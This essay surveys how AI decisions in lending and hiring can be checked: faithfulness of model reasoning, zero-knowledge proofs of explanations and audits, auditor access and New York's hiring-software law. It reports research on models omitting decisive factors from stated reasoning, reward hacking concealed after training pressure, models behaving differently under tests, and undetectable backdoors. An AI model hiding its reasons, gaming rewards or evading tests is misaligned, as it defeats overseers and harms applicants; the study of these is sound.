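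These tests can't find a reason that the text never mentions. Looking for one requires changing the case itself. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, with seven language models that decided on loans, job applications and university admissions. A separate language model suggested factors that might influence a decision, then wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one factor. Where the decision changed, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning gave the factor as a reason, even in passing, and they dropped any factor that came up in more than 30 percent of these cases. If a remaining factor didn't matter, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other, so they tested statistically for a clear imbalance.

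One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved one version of a loan application and refused another that differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was too serious a concern in the refusal but was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

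Most applicants would have got the same decision either way. For a third of the influences that Arcuschin and colleagues detected, the margin of error includes zero, so those effects are uncertain. In many other cases, the models did give the influence as a reason. But an applicant rejected because of one sentence would have read an orderly paragraph about debt and had no reason to doubt it. Testing the decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, was the way to find such an effect.

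Even when a model writes down what influenced it, the customer may not see it, because many services separate the model's "thinking" from the answer they display. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The hint was mentioned only in the thinking in 55.4 percent of these cases, in both the thinking and the answer in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. The thinking-only share ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent across models. Models usually acknowledged the professor's opinion in the answer, but they tended to leave out the leaked answer key.

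These figures are rough. Young searched for keywords, so a common word such as "pattern" could count as a mention by accident, while a paraphrase would not count. Some of the wrong answers would probably have occurred without the hint. In a companion study, Young found that measured faithfulness could shift by up to 30 percentage points depending on how the texts were classified. Still, the gap between thinking and answers is too large to come from stray keywords alone, and an applicant who sees only the answer is worse informed than an auditor who can read both.

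Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model may need little written reasoning to decide on a short loan file, in which case the reasoning it writes would be less likely to be faithful.

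### Google's training accident

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Developers often train models by automatically rewarding good results, and models learn shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn the reward without doing the task properly. A model might write code that passes the tests but solves nothing else. Google discovered the effect on reasoning by accident in one training run, when a penalty meant for such shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

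*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 percent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

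The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which supports Google's interpretation.

A lender could easily cause the same problem on purpose. If its model's reasoning mentioned applicants' postcodes, the lender might train the model to stop mentioning them. The reasoning could then omit postcodes while the decisions still depended on them. A proof like Solberg's, which covers every token, could establish that the committed model wrote this reasoning, but it would not reveal that the reasoning left out something the decision depended on.

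*Position* (2026) describes a more promising approach, which is to test the reasons a model gives. If the stated reason for a decision is the debt ratio, a tester can change the ratio and check whether the decision changes as that reason implies. The same test can be used in training to reward a model for giving reasons that predict its behaviour.

### ExpProof: proving that an explanation is the real output

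*ExpProof*, by Yadav and colleagues, is a direct reply to Bordt and colleagues. It quotes their conclusion at the start, then tries to remove some of the ways a bank can manipulate explanations. As long as the model is secret, a bank can decide with one model and explain with another, or swap models for particular customers. It can run LIME with whatever settings produce the nicest result, or make up an explanation without running LIME at all. Customers could compare their explanations to look for contradictions, but no single customer has enough explanations to do this alone.

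The bank first commits to its weights and to a secret random number, r_p. The form of the model is public, and the settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment. A customer then submits a file and their own random number, r_v. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof covering each stage of the calculation.

**The random copies.** LIME changes the file at random, so a dishonest bank could repeat the process until a harmless explanation came up, like the official who reruns a visa lottery for a friend. In ExpProof, both random numbers determine the copies. The bank computes

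hᵢ = hash(r_p + r_v, i)

for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and turns these values into the changes it makes to the file. It had to fix r_p before it saw r_v, so it can't steer the result. The customer can't either, because r_p is secret.

The proof shows that the committed model gave the stated decision for the customer's file and the stated answers for all the copies. With 300 copies, it has to cover 301 runs of the model. If the chosen version of LIME weights the copies by distance, the proof uses a table of correct values for the exponential function.

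**The fitted formula.** Finding the best coefficients inside a proof would be slow. The bank finds them outside and proves only that they are good enough. For this it uses the duality gap, which is easiest to follow with one copy, one feature, a target of 1 and a penalty of 0.2. The bank then has to make this as small as possible:

L(b) = ½(b − 1)² + 0.2|b|

A second function, D(u) = u − ½u², never exceeds the smallest possible value of L when u is between −0.2 and 0.2. If the bank reports b = 0.8 and u = 0.2, L and D are both 0.18. The gap between them is zero, so no other coefficient can give a lower L. If the bank wanted to make the feature look less important and reported b = 0.3, L would be 0.305. D can't exceed 0.18 in the permitted range, so the gap would be at least 0.125, and a proof that allows a gap of 0.01 would fail. The check works the same way for hundreds of copies and many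 features. It allows a small gap because the proof uses whole numbers, and rounding makes the solution inexact.

Finally, the proof shows that the explanation contains the largest coefficients and that the bank hasn't left one out.

Yadav and colleagues tried this on three public datasets, one from a census and two about credit, with 14 to 23 features per person. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, or several hundred weights, and their random forests (models that combine the votes of many decision trees) had only five or six trees. Converting the networks to numbers with four decimal places lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point. On a server with 64 processors, with no special effort to divide the work among them, proving a standard LIME explanation for a network took up to about 1.5 minutes. The proof was at most about 13 kilobytes and took at most 0.12 seconds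 to check. Proofs for forests took somewhat longer to produce and were somewhat larger, at about two minutes and 16 kilobytes for the version of LIME that the researchers recommend.

They also tested a variant called BorderLIME to address the problem of empty explanations. It moves away from the customer's file in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed. For the two-condition rule, it might stop at a ratio just below 0.40, where debt would almost certainly appear in the explanation. The extra search raised proof time to 4.85 minutes for networks and 8.46 minutes for forests.

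These models are small, but many lenders use small ones. The 301 runs would be a heavier burden with a language model. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per request, proving 301 separate runs of a public model would cost about 19 dollars.

### What a proven explanation still leaves open

A valid ExpProof proof rules out using a different model for the explanation, using a special model for certain customers, hand-picking the random copies, and inventing the list of reasons. This improves on an ordinary letter, which a customer has to take on trust.

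The bank must choose a method and its settings before it knows the customer, and can't change them from case to case. This limits the choices that worried Bordt and colleagues, but the bank can still choose badly. If the lender with the two-condition rule committed to copies that change the debt ratio by no more than one percentage point, our applicant's letter would leave out debt, and the attached proof would still be valid. If the settings were public, consumer groups could at least object to them.

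The duality gap also leaves the bank some freedom. It shows that the formula fits almost as well as possible, but other formulas may fit equally well. Suppose a file contains both yearly income and monthly salary, and the salary is almost always a twelfth of the income. If the random copies preserved that ratio, the software could put most of the coefficient on either feature with little change in the fit. LIME normally changes features independently, which reduces this problem but also produces the mismatched files that a model designed to deceive can exploit.

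Yadav and colleagues say that ExpProof can't stop a bank from corrupting the model. A bank can train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocuous explanations, by adding a term to the training goal that rewards such explanations. The lender that judges real files by postcode and artificial ones by income could commit to a model containing both rules and prove every explanation. Yadav and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof of training as a remedy but leave it to other research. Such a proof would help only if somebody also examined the training goal and the data, since a bank could prove that it had followed a dishonest training procedure exactly. The researchers regard ExpProof as one of several requirements, alongside explanations that are faithful, stable and hard to manipulate.

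A counterfactual would be cheaper to prove than a LIME explanation. In the notation used earlier, the lender would have to show:

The prover knows weights w such that Com(w) = c, f_w(x) = 1 and f_w(x′) = 0.

This takes two runs of the model instead of 301, and the applicant learns for certain that the committed model would have approved the file x′. Proving that x′ is the *nearest* such file is much harder, because it requires showing that the model would refuse every nearer file. A true counterfactual can also mislead the applicant. The lender that secretly decides by postcode could prove that it would have approved a file with a higher income and everything else unchanged. In that file the ratio doesn't match the income and debt payments, so the model uses its harmless rule. If the applicant then got a better-paid job and applied again, the three numbers would match, and the model would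 refuse the loan because of the postcode. The applicant or a regulator should therefore insist that x′ be a file a real person could have.

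## What audits can establish

A refused applicant who receives a proven explanation can check one decision. An auditor is needed to find out how the lender treats thousands of other people, and can run the model on as many files as the lender or the law allows. But an audit described as "independent" may involve months of testing or only an afternoon with the company's own documents.

### The parts of an audit

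*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as comparing what a system does with what people expect of it, as part of a wider process of holding somebody accountable. The comparison needs a standard, an auditor, access to the system and evidence of how it performs. Accountability also requires consequences, because otherwise the company can ignore the report.

Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to the invented lender to check whether its scorecard disadvantages women. The scorecard passes if women's approval rate is at least four-fifths of men's. The lender hands over last year's applications, and the auditor runs 100 from men and 100 from women through the scorecard. The scorecard approves 60 of the men and 45 of the women, a ratio of 0.75, so it fails. The regulator gives the lender three months to change it.

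What an audit can establish depends largely on how precise its standard is. Raji and colleagues advise against asking simply whether a system is biased. It is more useful to ask, for example, whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act. But even a precise standard can omit something important. For years, the US government's regular test of facial recognition software didn't compare demographic groups, so it didn't reveal that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The test included that comparison only after outside researchers had made one.

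### Outputs, weights and documents

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and the values it computes as it runs, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as the training data, source code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

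For the invented scorecard, black-box access is almost as good as seeing the weights, since an auditor can work them out from four well-chosen files. This doesn't work for a neural network. If the network contains a hidden rule that affects one applicant in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random files has about a 90 percent chance of never triggering it, and needs about 30,000 files for a 95 percent chance of triggering it at least once. Casper and colleagues make the general point that auditors can find a fault by examining outputs, but can't rule one out from any finite number of them without further assumptions.

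Black-box results also depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases alone. Outputs alone cannot show which part of a system is responsible for a result, as Camargo argued in discussing hidden layers.

With the weights, an auditor can search for failures much more efficiently. Instead of guessing, software can calculate how a small change to each input would shift the output and use the results to move towards a failure. An auditor can also look inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. To show that it doesn't, black-box tests can only collect answers without flattery. Finding no difference in the chatbot's internal numbers between users who call themselves conservative and those who call themselves liberal would be stronger evidence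 that it treats them alike. The methods for reading such numbers are still imperfect, so an auditor might miss a difference by using the wrong tool.

Further training can reveal a language model's hidden abilities. Developers often train a model not to give harmful answers, but training it on a small number of new examples can undo this. An auditor who can train the model can find out how easily that happens before somebody else does.

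Auditors can learn things from documents and staff that they can't learn from the weights. If an auditor finds that the lender deducts 40 points for a missed payment, they need to read the credit committee's minutes or ask a member of the committee to learn why. Casper and colleagues add that auditors can work out where to look if they know how a developer built a system. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow section of society, the auditor can test for the prejudices such a group might have. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

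*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, because it works for every type of model, lets auditors test situations that haven't arisen yet, and shows how the system actually behaves. That minimum may still not be enough, but the argument seems right for credit. Outputs on realistic files are the most direct evidence of how a lender treats people, which is also why Bordt and colleagues recommended testing decisions over reading explanations. But the paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, since they are faithful only if the lender uses the same system for its customers as it gave the auditor.

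Companies object that deeper access could leak their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, who handle confidential accounts under strict legal duties. Few AI developers had accepted such arrangements by January 2024. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading systems had worked with black-box access and, at most, a few documents.

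### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company's own employees usually have the best access. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for internal audits that covers all of a system's development, so that staff can find problems before release. But employees depend on the company they are auditing. *Outsider Oversight* mentions reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

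Hiring an outside firm doesn't necessarily solve this. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of just one of its assessments. The auditor didn't independently evaluate HireVue's data or models, and people had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the results. Raji and colleagues conclude that when a company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and has few obligations afterwards, an outside audit may be no different in practice from an internal one.

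Research in other fields supports auditor independence. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common fund instead of from the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose lenient ones. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. But independence isn't enough by itself. Food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time on how to apply the health code, though training and peer review made them more consistent.

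Raji and colleagues therefore want a regulator or a central fund to choose and pay auditors of AI systems. An oversight board would set standards, and a public register would contain at least a summary of every audit. They acknowledge that their evidence is selective, since it comes from many industries. The finding about payment seems likely to carry over to AI, because an auditor that hopes for another contract has the same reason to be lenient whether it inspects factories or scorecards.

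### Power's doubts about auditing

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, raised a more basic objection. As auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, auditors of these places often checked the organisation's own controls instead of the work itself. For example, they checked whether a hospital had a procedure for reviewing mistakes. Organisations learned to produce records that were easy to check.

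It is also hard to tell whether an audit has worked. A clean report may mean that all is well or that the auditor missed something, and readers usually can't find out which. Power argued that checking can therefore become a ritual that gives people comfort but little knowledge. If a scandal follows a clean report, people usually demand more audits.

Some of the research Raji and colleagues collected fits this description. Very detailed accounting standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgment. Public hygiene grades for restaurants were inflated, and one grading scheme drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

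### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of Power's thesis because it made audits compulsory and public. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to choose people for jobs or promotions have had to have it independently audited every year for racial and gender bias and post the results on their websites. They must also tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls this the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial products.

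The audits report a figure that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as follows:

impact ratio = (share of a group that the software selects) / (share of the most successful group that it selects)

If the software selects 40 percent of men and 28 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

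Some software scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score on the whole list. *Local Law 144* (2023), by Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who work for a company that carries out such audits, showed that this comparison can miss bias. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

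The ratio also doesn't show whether the software picks people who are good at the job, or how it treats older or disabled applicants. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, because figures for so few people are unreliable. *Null Compliance* found that about a fifth of all ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. Some auditors check more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires auditors to check the company's governance and its own risk assessment before they turn to the bias figures.

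In late 2023, 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The students often clicked through more than 15 pages without finding anything. None of the audits explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

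These numbers can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same program, and only the one that gave its score the most weight would need an audit. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell a violation from a legitimate exemption.

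Almost all the published results were good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that figure. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the software, but it didn't reply when the researchers asked. An employer with bad figures has good reason to hide them, because publishing them could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost much more than the maximum fine of $547,500 a year for not publishing.

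More audits appeared later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they knew of up to early November 2024, 116 in total. That is still few for a city with so many employers, though nobody knows how many of them should have published one.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at 32 companies, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing, handled complaints badly and reviewed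 the bias audits inadequately, according to a notice from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Power's thesis explains only part of this. A job applicant who reads a page of ratios above 0.8 is reassured but learns little, because employers with worse ratios may not have published theirs. But the auditors measured how the software treated people, not just whether an employer had a policy on bias. If the audit firms' accounts are right, some audits found what the law was meant to uncover, and the employers didn't publish the results. The audit of the department was also far from a ritual, since it reviewed the same companies again and reached a different result. New York's law would probably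 work better if employers had to file every audit with the city and couldn't decide for themselves whether they needed one.

### Proving the result of an audit test

An employer or lender that publishes a good result may also have made it up. If the model is secret, outsiders can't repeat the test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use zero-knowledge proofs to solve this problem. The company proves the model's output for every file in a test dataset, then proves that it calculated the overall result correctly. In the notation used earlier, the invented lender could show:

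The prover knows weights w such that Com(w) = c and, on the test files D, f_w approves women at a rate at least 0.8 times that of men.

This proves more than that a program ran. A scorecard that deducted 100 points from every woman would probably fail, so the lender could not produce a valid proof. It could still prove each individual score. The proof would be evidence about how the hidden rule treats people, at least on the test files.

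The simplest way to publish such a proof is to bundle the individual proofs with the model's outputs. Anyone can then calculate other figures from the outputs, such as the results for each age group. But publishing the outputs of the lender's scorecard would also reveal its weights. A further proof can combine the results and reveal only the final figure. This keeps the weights secret, but outsiders can no longer use the outputs to look for anything the test wasn't designed to find.

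The time required depends on the size of the model and the number of test files. South and colleagues needed 0.1 seconds per file for a regression model with about 30 parameters, so a test with 10,000 files would take about 17 minutes. A small neural network with 3,600 parameters took 0.3 seconds per file. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, each output took about 46 minutes, so 10,000 of them would take almost 11 months on one machine. Newer systems such as Solberg's are far faster for language models. For the kind of scorecard many lenders use, even South and colleagues' 2024 method is fast enough.

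### Proving that one person was treated fairly

A good average says little about any one applicant. FairProof, a system that Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2024, before Yadav's work on ExpProof, certifies a hidden neural network's fairness to an individual. The idea is that similar people should get the same decision, whatever their sex, race or other sensitive characteristics. For an applicant with the file x, the company proves:

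An audit can establish that the prover knows weights w that match the commitment c (Com(w) = c) and produce the same output for x and every file x′ within distance ε of it (f_w(x′) = f_w(x)), whatever sensitive characteristics x′ contains.

The certificate gives a value of ε, and a larger value means the decision stays the same for a wider range of similar people. This claim covers every file in that range, including countless ones nobody has submitted, so running the model on examples can't establish it. FairProof relies on the fact that networks of this type divide the possible files into regions and apply a simple weighted sum in each. The proof can therefore work through the nearby regions and show that the decision doesn't change in any of them. This is practical only for very small networks, for which a certificate takes minutes.

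Suppose the invented lender's files also recorded sex, and a secret rule added 40 points for men. If our applicant were a woman, she would be refused with 532 points, while a man with an otherwise identical file would get 572 and the loan. So no certificate could exist for her, even with ε at zero. With the real scorecard, which ignores sex, the lender could prove a positive ε. That would establish something substantive about her own case, which a proof of execution can't do.

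But as with counterfactuals, the result depends on how one measures distance, even for the same scorecard and applicant. If 1,000 euros of income, one percentage point of debt and one missed payment each count as one step, an otherwise identical file without the missed payment is one step away and gets the loan, so ε must be less than 1. If a missed payment counts as 20 steps, the nearest approved file is the one found earlier, about 13.4 steps away, and ε can be almost that large. Somebody has to decide whether a person with a missed payment and a person without one are similar enough to deserve the same decision, which is much of what the applicant and the lender disagree about.

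The certificate also wouldn't reveal that a lender uses postcodes as a stand-in for race if the distance measure places different postcodes far apart.

### Choosing the dataset, the measure and the threshold

The choice of test files matters just as much for group statistics. The scorecard that approved 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women had a ratio of 0.75 and failed. Suppose the lender adds files for 100 men and 100 women with high incomes and no debts, and the scorecard approves them all. It has then approved 160 of 200 men (80 percent) and 145 of 200 women (72.5 percent). The ratio rises to 0.91, so the lender can produce a valid proof that the unchanged scorecard passed.

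The choice of measure also matters. In the larger set of files, the scorecard refuses 20 percent of the men and 27.5 percent of the women. Women are still refused almost 1.4 times as often as men, even though the ratio of approval rates passes the 0.8 threshold. That threshold is also a convention, and a lender could meet it while refusing many women who would have repaid.

South and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A lender could also train a model specifically to do well on a known test. A regulator could make that harder by keeping its test files secret until the lender had committed to the model's weights. The regulator could also choose the measure and threshold after hearing from lenders and the people they refuse. A cryptographic proof would then show that the lender passed the test, but the regulator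 would still have to give reasons for thinking the test was a good one.

### Proofs as evidence under the AI Act

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* adds proofs to a company's ordinary process for building and running AI models. Its framework, ZKMLOps, helps the company choose a proof system, stores the necessary files and guides an auditor through the steps. It is meant to produce evidence of compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act. Most of the Act's requirements for credit scoring won't apply until December 2027.

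In the framework's main example, a bank proves that a credit risk score came from the approved model and a file on an approved list. The public part of the proof contains the score, a commitment to the model and the root of a Merkle tree that covers the list. The proof is mostly about which computation ran, although the framework could also support proofs about bias in a dataset. The researchers tested only the checking of individual outputs and haven't yet tried the framework at a real company.

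On an Apple desktop computer, a proof for a logistic regression with 110 parameters took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the proof system. A small neural network with 7,800 parameters took 0.7 seconds, and image models with up to 3.5 million parameters took just under 8 seconds. Running the logistic regression without a proof takes about five millionths of a second, so proving it is roughly 100,000 times slower. Half a second is negligible for an auditor who asks about one decision, but for a service that makes thousands of decisions a second, the paper suggests proving a random sample.

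The framework's software returns "compliant" when the proof is valid. This is a poor label because an approved model that discriminates would get the same result. The paper is more careful elsewhere and leaves several checks to the auditor, including whether the bank uses the model covered by the proof.

### Another model after the audit

Suppose the lender shows its auditor a scorecard that deducts 20 points for a missed payment, then deducts 40 from real applicants. The auditor may do excellent work, but the report describes a scorecard that no applicant ever faced. A commitment can prevent this if the lender uses it at every stage:

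1. The lender publishes the commitment c before the audit.
2. The auditor confirms that the model under test matches c, either by opening the commitment or by checking a proof.
3. The auditor prints c in the report.
4. The lender attaches to each later decision a proof that refers to c.

An applicant can then compare the string in the proof with the one in the report. If the lender used the stricter scorecard, it can't prove our applicant's score of 532, because the audited scorecard gives 552.

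Proving every decision may take too much computation for a large model, so South and colleagues suggest that the company save what it needs for a proof when it makes each decision, and produce the proof only if somebody challenges that decision. If the company has used another model for 10 percent of its decisions and an auditor challenges 50 at random, the chance that none came from the other model is about half a percent.

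A challenge can succeed only if the two models give different outputs. If our applicant's letter said only "refused", the lender could prove the refusal with either model, because both 552 and 532 are below the pass mark of 570. As South and colleagues acknowledge, a proof made afterwards shows that the company has a model that can produce this output, but not that it used that model at the time. Lenders should therefore have to disclose the exact score, at least to the auditor.

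The auditor also needs a complete list of decisions to choose from. A company could still keep producing proofs about the audited model while its servers run a different one, a problem *Show Me You Comply* calls the "deployment integrity gap." The paper suggests closing the gap with hardware attestation, signed logs of every model the servers load, or a chain of hashes that covers every input and output. The first two show which model was on the server, and the chain makes it hard to remove a decision from the record later.

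None of this would catch a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The Volkswagen cars in the 2015 emissions scandal had software that detected an official test and reduced pollution until the test was over. The same software ran during tests and on the road, so a commitment to it would have been valid. A commitment to the lender's model built to fool LIME would also be valid, even though that model treats invented files differently from real ones. The best defence is to test the model on real applications that the lender couldn't have predicted when it committed to the weights.

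A commitment also ties an audit to one version of the model. Once the lender changes a single weight, the old proofs no longer apply to the model in use. New York's law requires a new audit only once a year, and an employer's software may change many times in between. A lender with a simple scorecard could rerun the regulator's test after each change and have a new proof in less than half an hour. Someone would still have to check the test files occasionally, in case they no longer resemble those of current applicants.

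## When a valid proof is taken for understanding

Researchers who build proof systems for AI, known as zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML), are usually careful about what a valid proof does not establish. However, companies that sell the technology often promise that customers will understand the model or can rely on it to be safe.

### From "this ran" to "this is why"

Lagrange's *DeepProve*, a web page about a zkML product, accurately lists the two things the software can prove, which are that an AI system used the expected model and that it computed the result according to that model. Further down, Lagrange promises that customers can "understand and verify AI logic". But if the invented lender attached such a proof to its refusal, the applicant still wouldn't learn that they lost 40 points for the missed payment unless the lender also explained the rule.

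Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "black box", which can mean either that a model is secret or that it is so complicated that even people who can see every weight don't understand it. Chainlink's *Understanding Verifiable AI* presents cryptographic proofs as a solution to "the AI black box problem". A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check a secret model's computation, but it doesn't make the model any simpler.

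"Correct" is ambiguous too. Lagrange writes that "every inference can be mathematically proven correct", but for a cryptographer this means only that the output is what the model gives for that input. By this standard, a chatbot's false statement is correct as long as the committed chatbot produced it. Chainlink says that users can't tell when a model hallucinates (makes something up) or works with tampered data, then claims that proofs solve this. A proof can expose a swapped model or an altered input, but not a hallucination, because a model can hallucinate while running exactly as designed. TechRadar's *Why AI needs zkML*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the zkML company Polyhedra, makes the same leap. It asks how anyone can know whether information from an AI is accurate, and answers that zkML ensures outputs are "produced as expected".

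The step to "this is safe" is larger. Lagrange says its product helps "prevent harmful or deceptive AI behavior", and gives the example of AI systems that use one strategy to pass safety tests and another after release. A single set of weights can do both, as the software in the Volkswagen cars did, and every proof would still be valid. Calling the model safe requires knowing how it behaves in situations the tests didn't cover.

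Chainlink also suggests that a bank could give a loan applicant proof that the decision came from "an approved, unbiased algorithm". The applicant could check that the algorithm was approved if a regulator had published the cryptographic commitment to the scorecard it approved, but checking that it was unbiased would require a separate audit.

On the same page, Chainlink promises that companies can "prove regulatory compliance efficiently". Proofs could help a lender show that nobody had altered its records. But every Robodebt demand could have come with a valid proof, and the scheme would still have been unlawful. To establish that a decision is lawful, someone has to compare the rule and the procedure with the law. Chainlink lists high costs, delays and a shortage of experts as limitations, but not the need for this comparison. According to a disclaimer, a language model wrote the text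 or substantially helped, so it may not reflect what the company's engineers believe, though it still shows what customers are being told.

### Proponents who draw the line

Some accounts of the technology are accurate. Fortune (2023) reported zkML startups' claim that outsiders can verify whether a company used the algorithm it promised. In its example, OpenAI proves, without revealing the model's weights, that its chatbot wrote a poem, and nobody would take this as proof that the poem is good.

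Anchuri and colleagues state that their method deals with the outputs of "an already correctly trained model", so they assume the model was trained well. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes another check on language models that takes little compute, acknowledges that its commitment fixes the record of a computation but doesn't establish that the claimed model produced it. The method also checks only a sample of the steps, so its guarantee is statistical.

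South and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind the proof toolkit EZKL, warn that a proof can't improve a poor evaluation. They also warn that a proven score on a secret test would be "information-free in a vacuum", because outsiders wouldn't know what the model had been good at. They think that dealing with bias also requires changing the values and norms of the people who build AI.

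Other cryptographers have shown that a valid certificate can mislead in practice. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) obtained one for a model that was over 99 percent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 percent accurate on new data of the same kind. They warn of "a false sense of security", but they don't reject certification, and they designed a procedure that provably prevents such misleading certificates if the auditor uses test data independent of the model and its training.

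### Behaviour that no feasible test can find

A valid proof can't stand in for knowledge of the model, because the model itself may contain a hidden backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company has kept a secret way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell approvals to the bank's customers.

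Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about whether the bank could detect the tampering. The first applies to any model and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. It shows that an examiner who can only submit files and see the decisions can't feasibly find even one file on which the tampered model differs from the original. The second covers only certain fairly simple models, including neural networks with a single hidden layer. It shows that even an examiner who sees all the weights and the training data can't feasibly detect the tampering, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

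In the second case, the following holds for every test T that a computer can run in a feasible time:

|Pr[T flags the tampered model] − Pr[T flags an honest model]| ≤ negl(λ)

As before, negl(λ) is negligibly small. A test could flag both models or neither, but it couldn't tell them apart.

A proof of correct execution works equally well for the tampered model. The bank could commit to that model in good faith and prove every decision. A customer who had bought an approval would get the loan and a valid proof, because the committed model did approve the altered application.

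The inequality also limits what anyone can hide this way. If the tampered model refused women noticeably more often than an untampered one would, an auditor could tell the two apart by counting approvals. Auditing approval rates therefore remains useful, and the hidden behaviour must be confined to files that almost never occur naturally.

The invented scorecard has even less room for a hidden rule. The auditor knows it is a weighted sum of three facts plus a constant, and the proof enforces that form, so it couldn't contain a rule about the last digits of the loan amount. The form of a large neural network is public too, but it is flexible enough to encode a great many rules.

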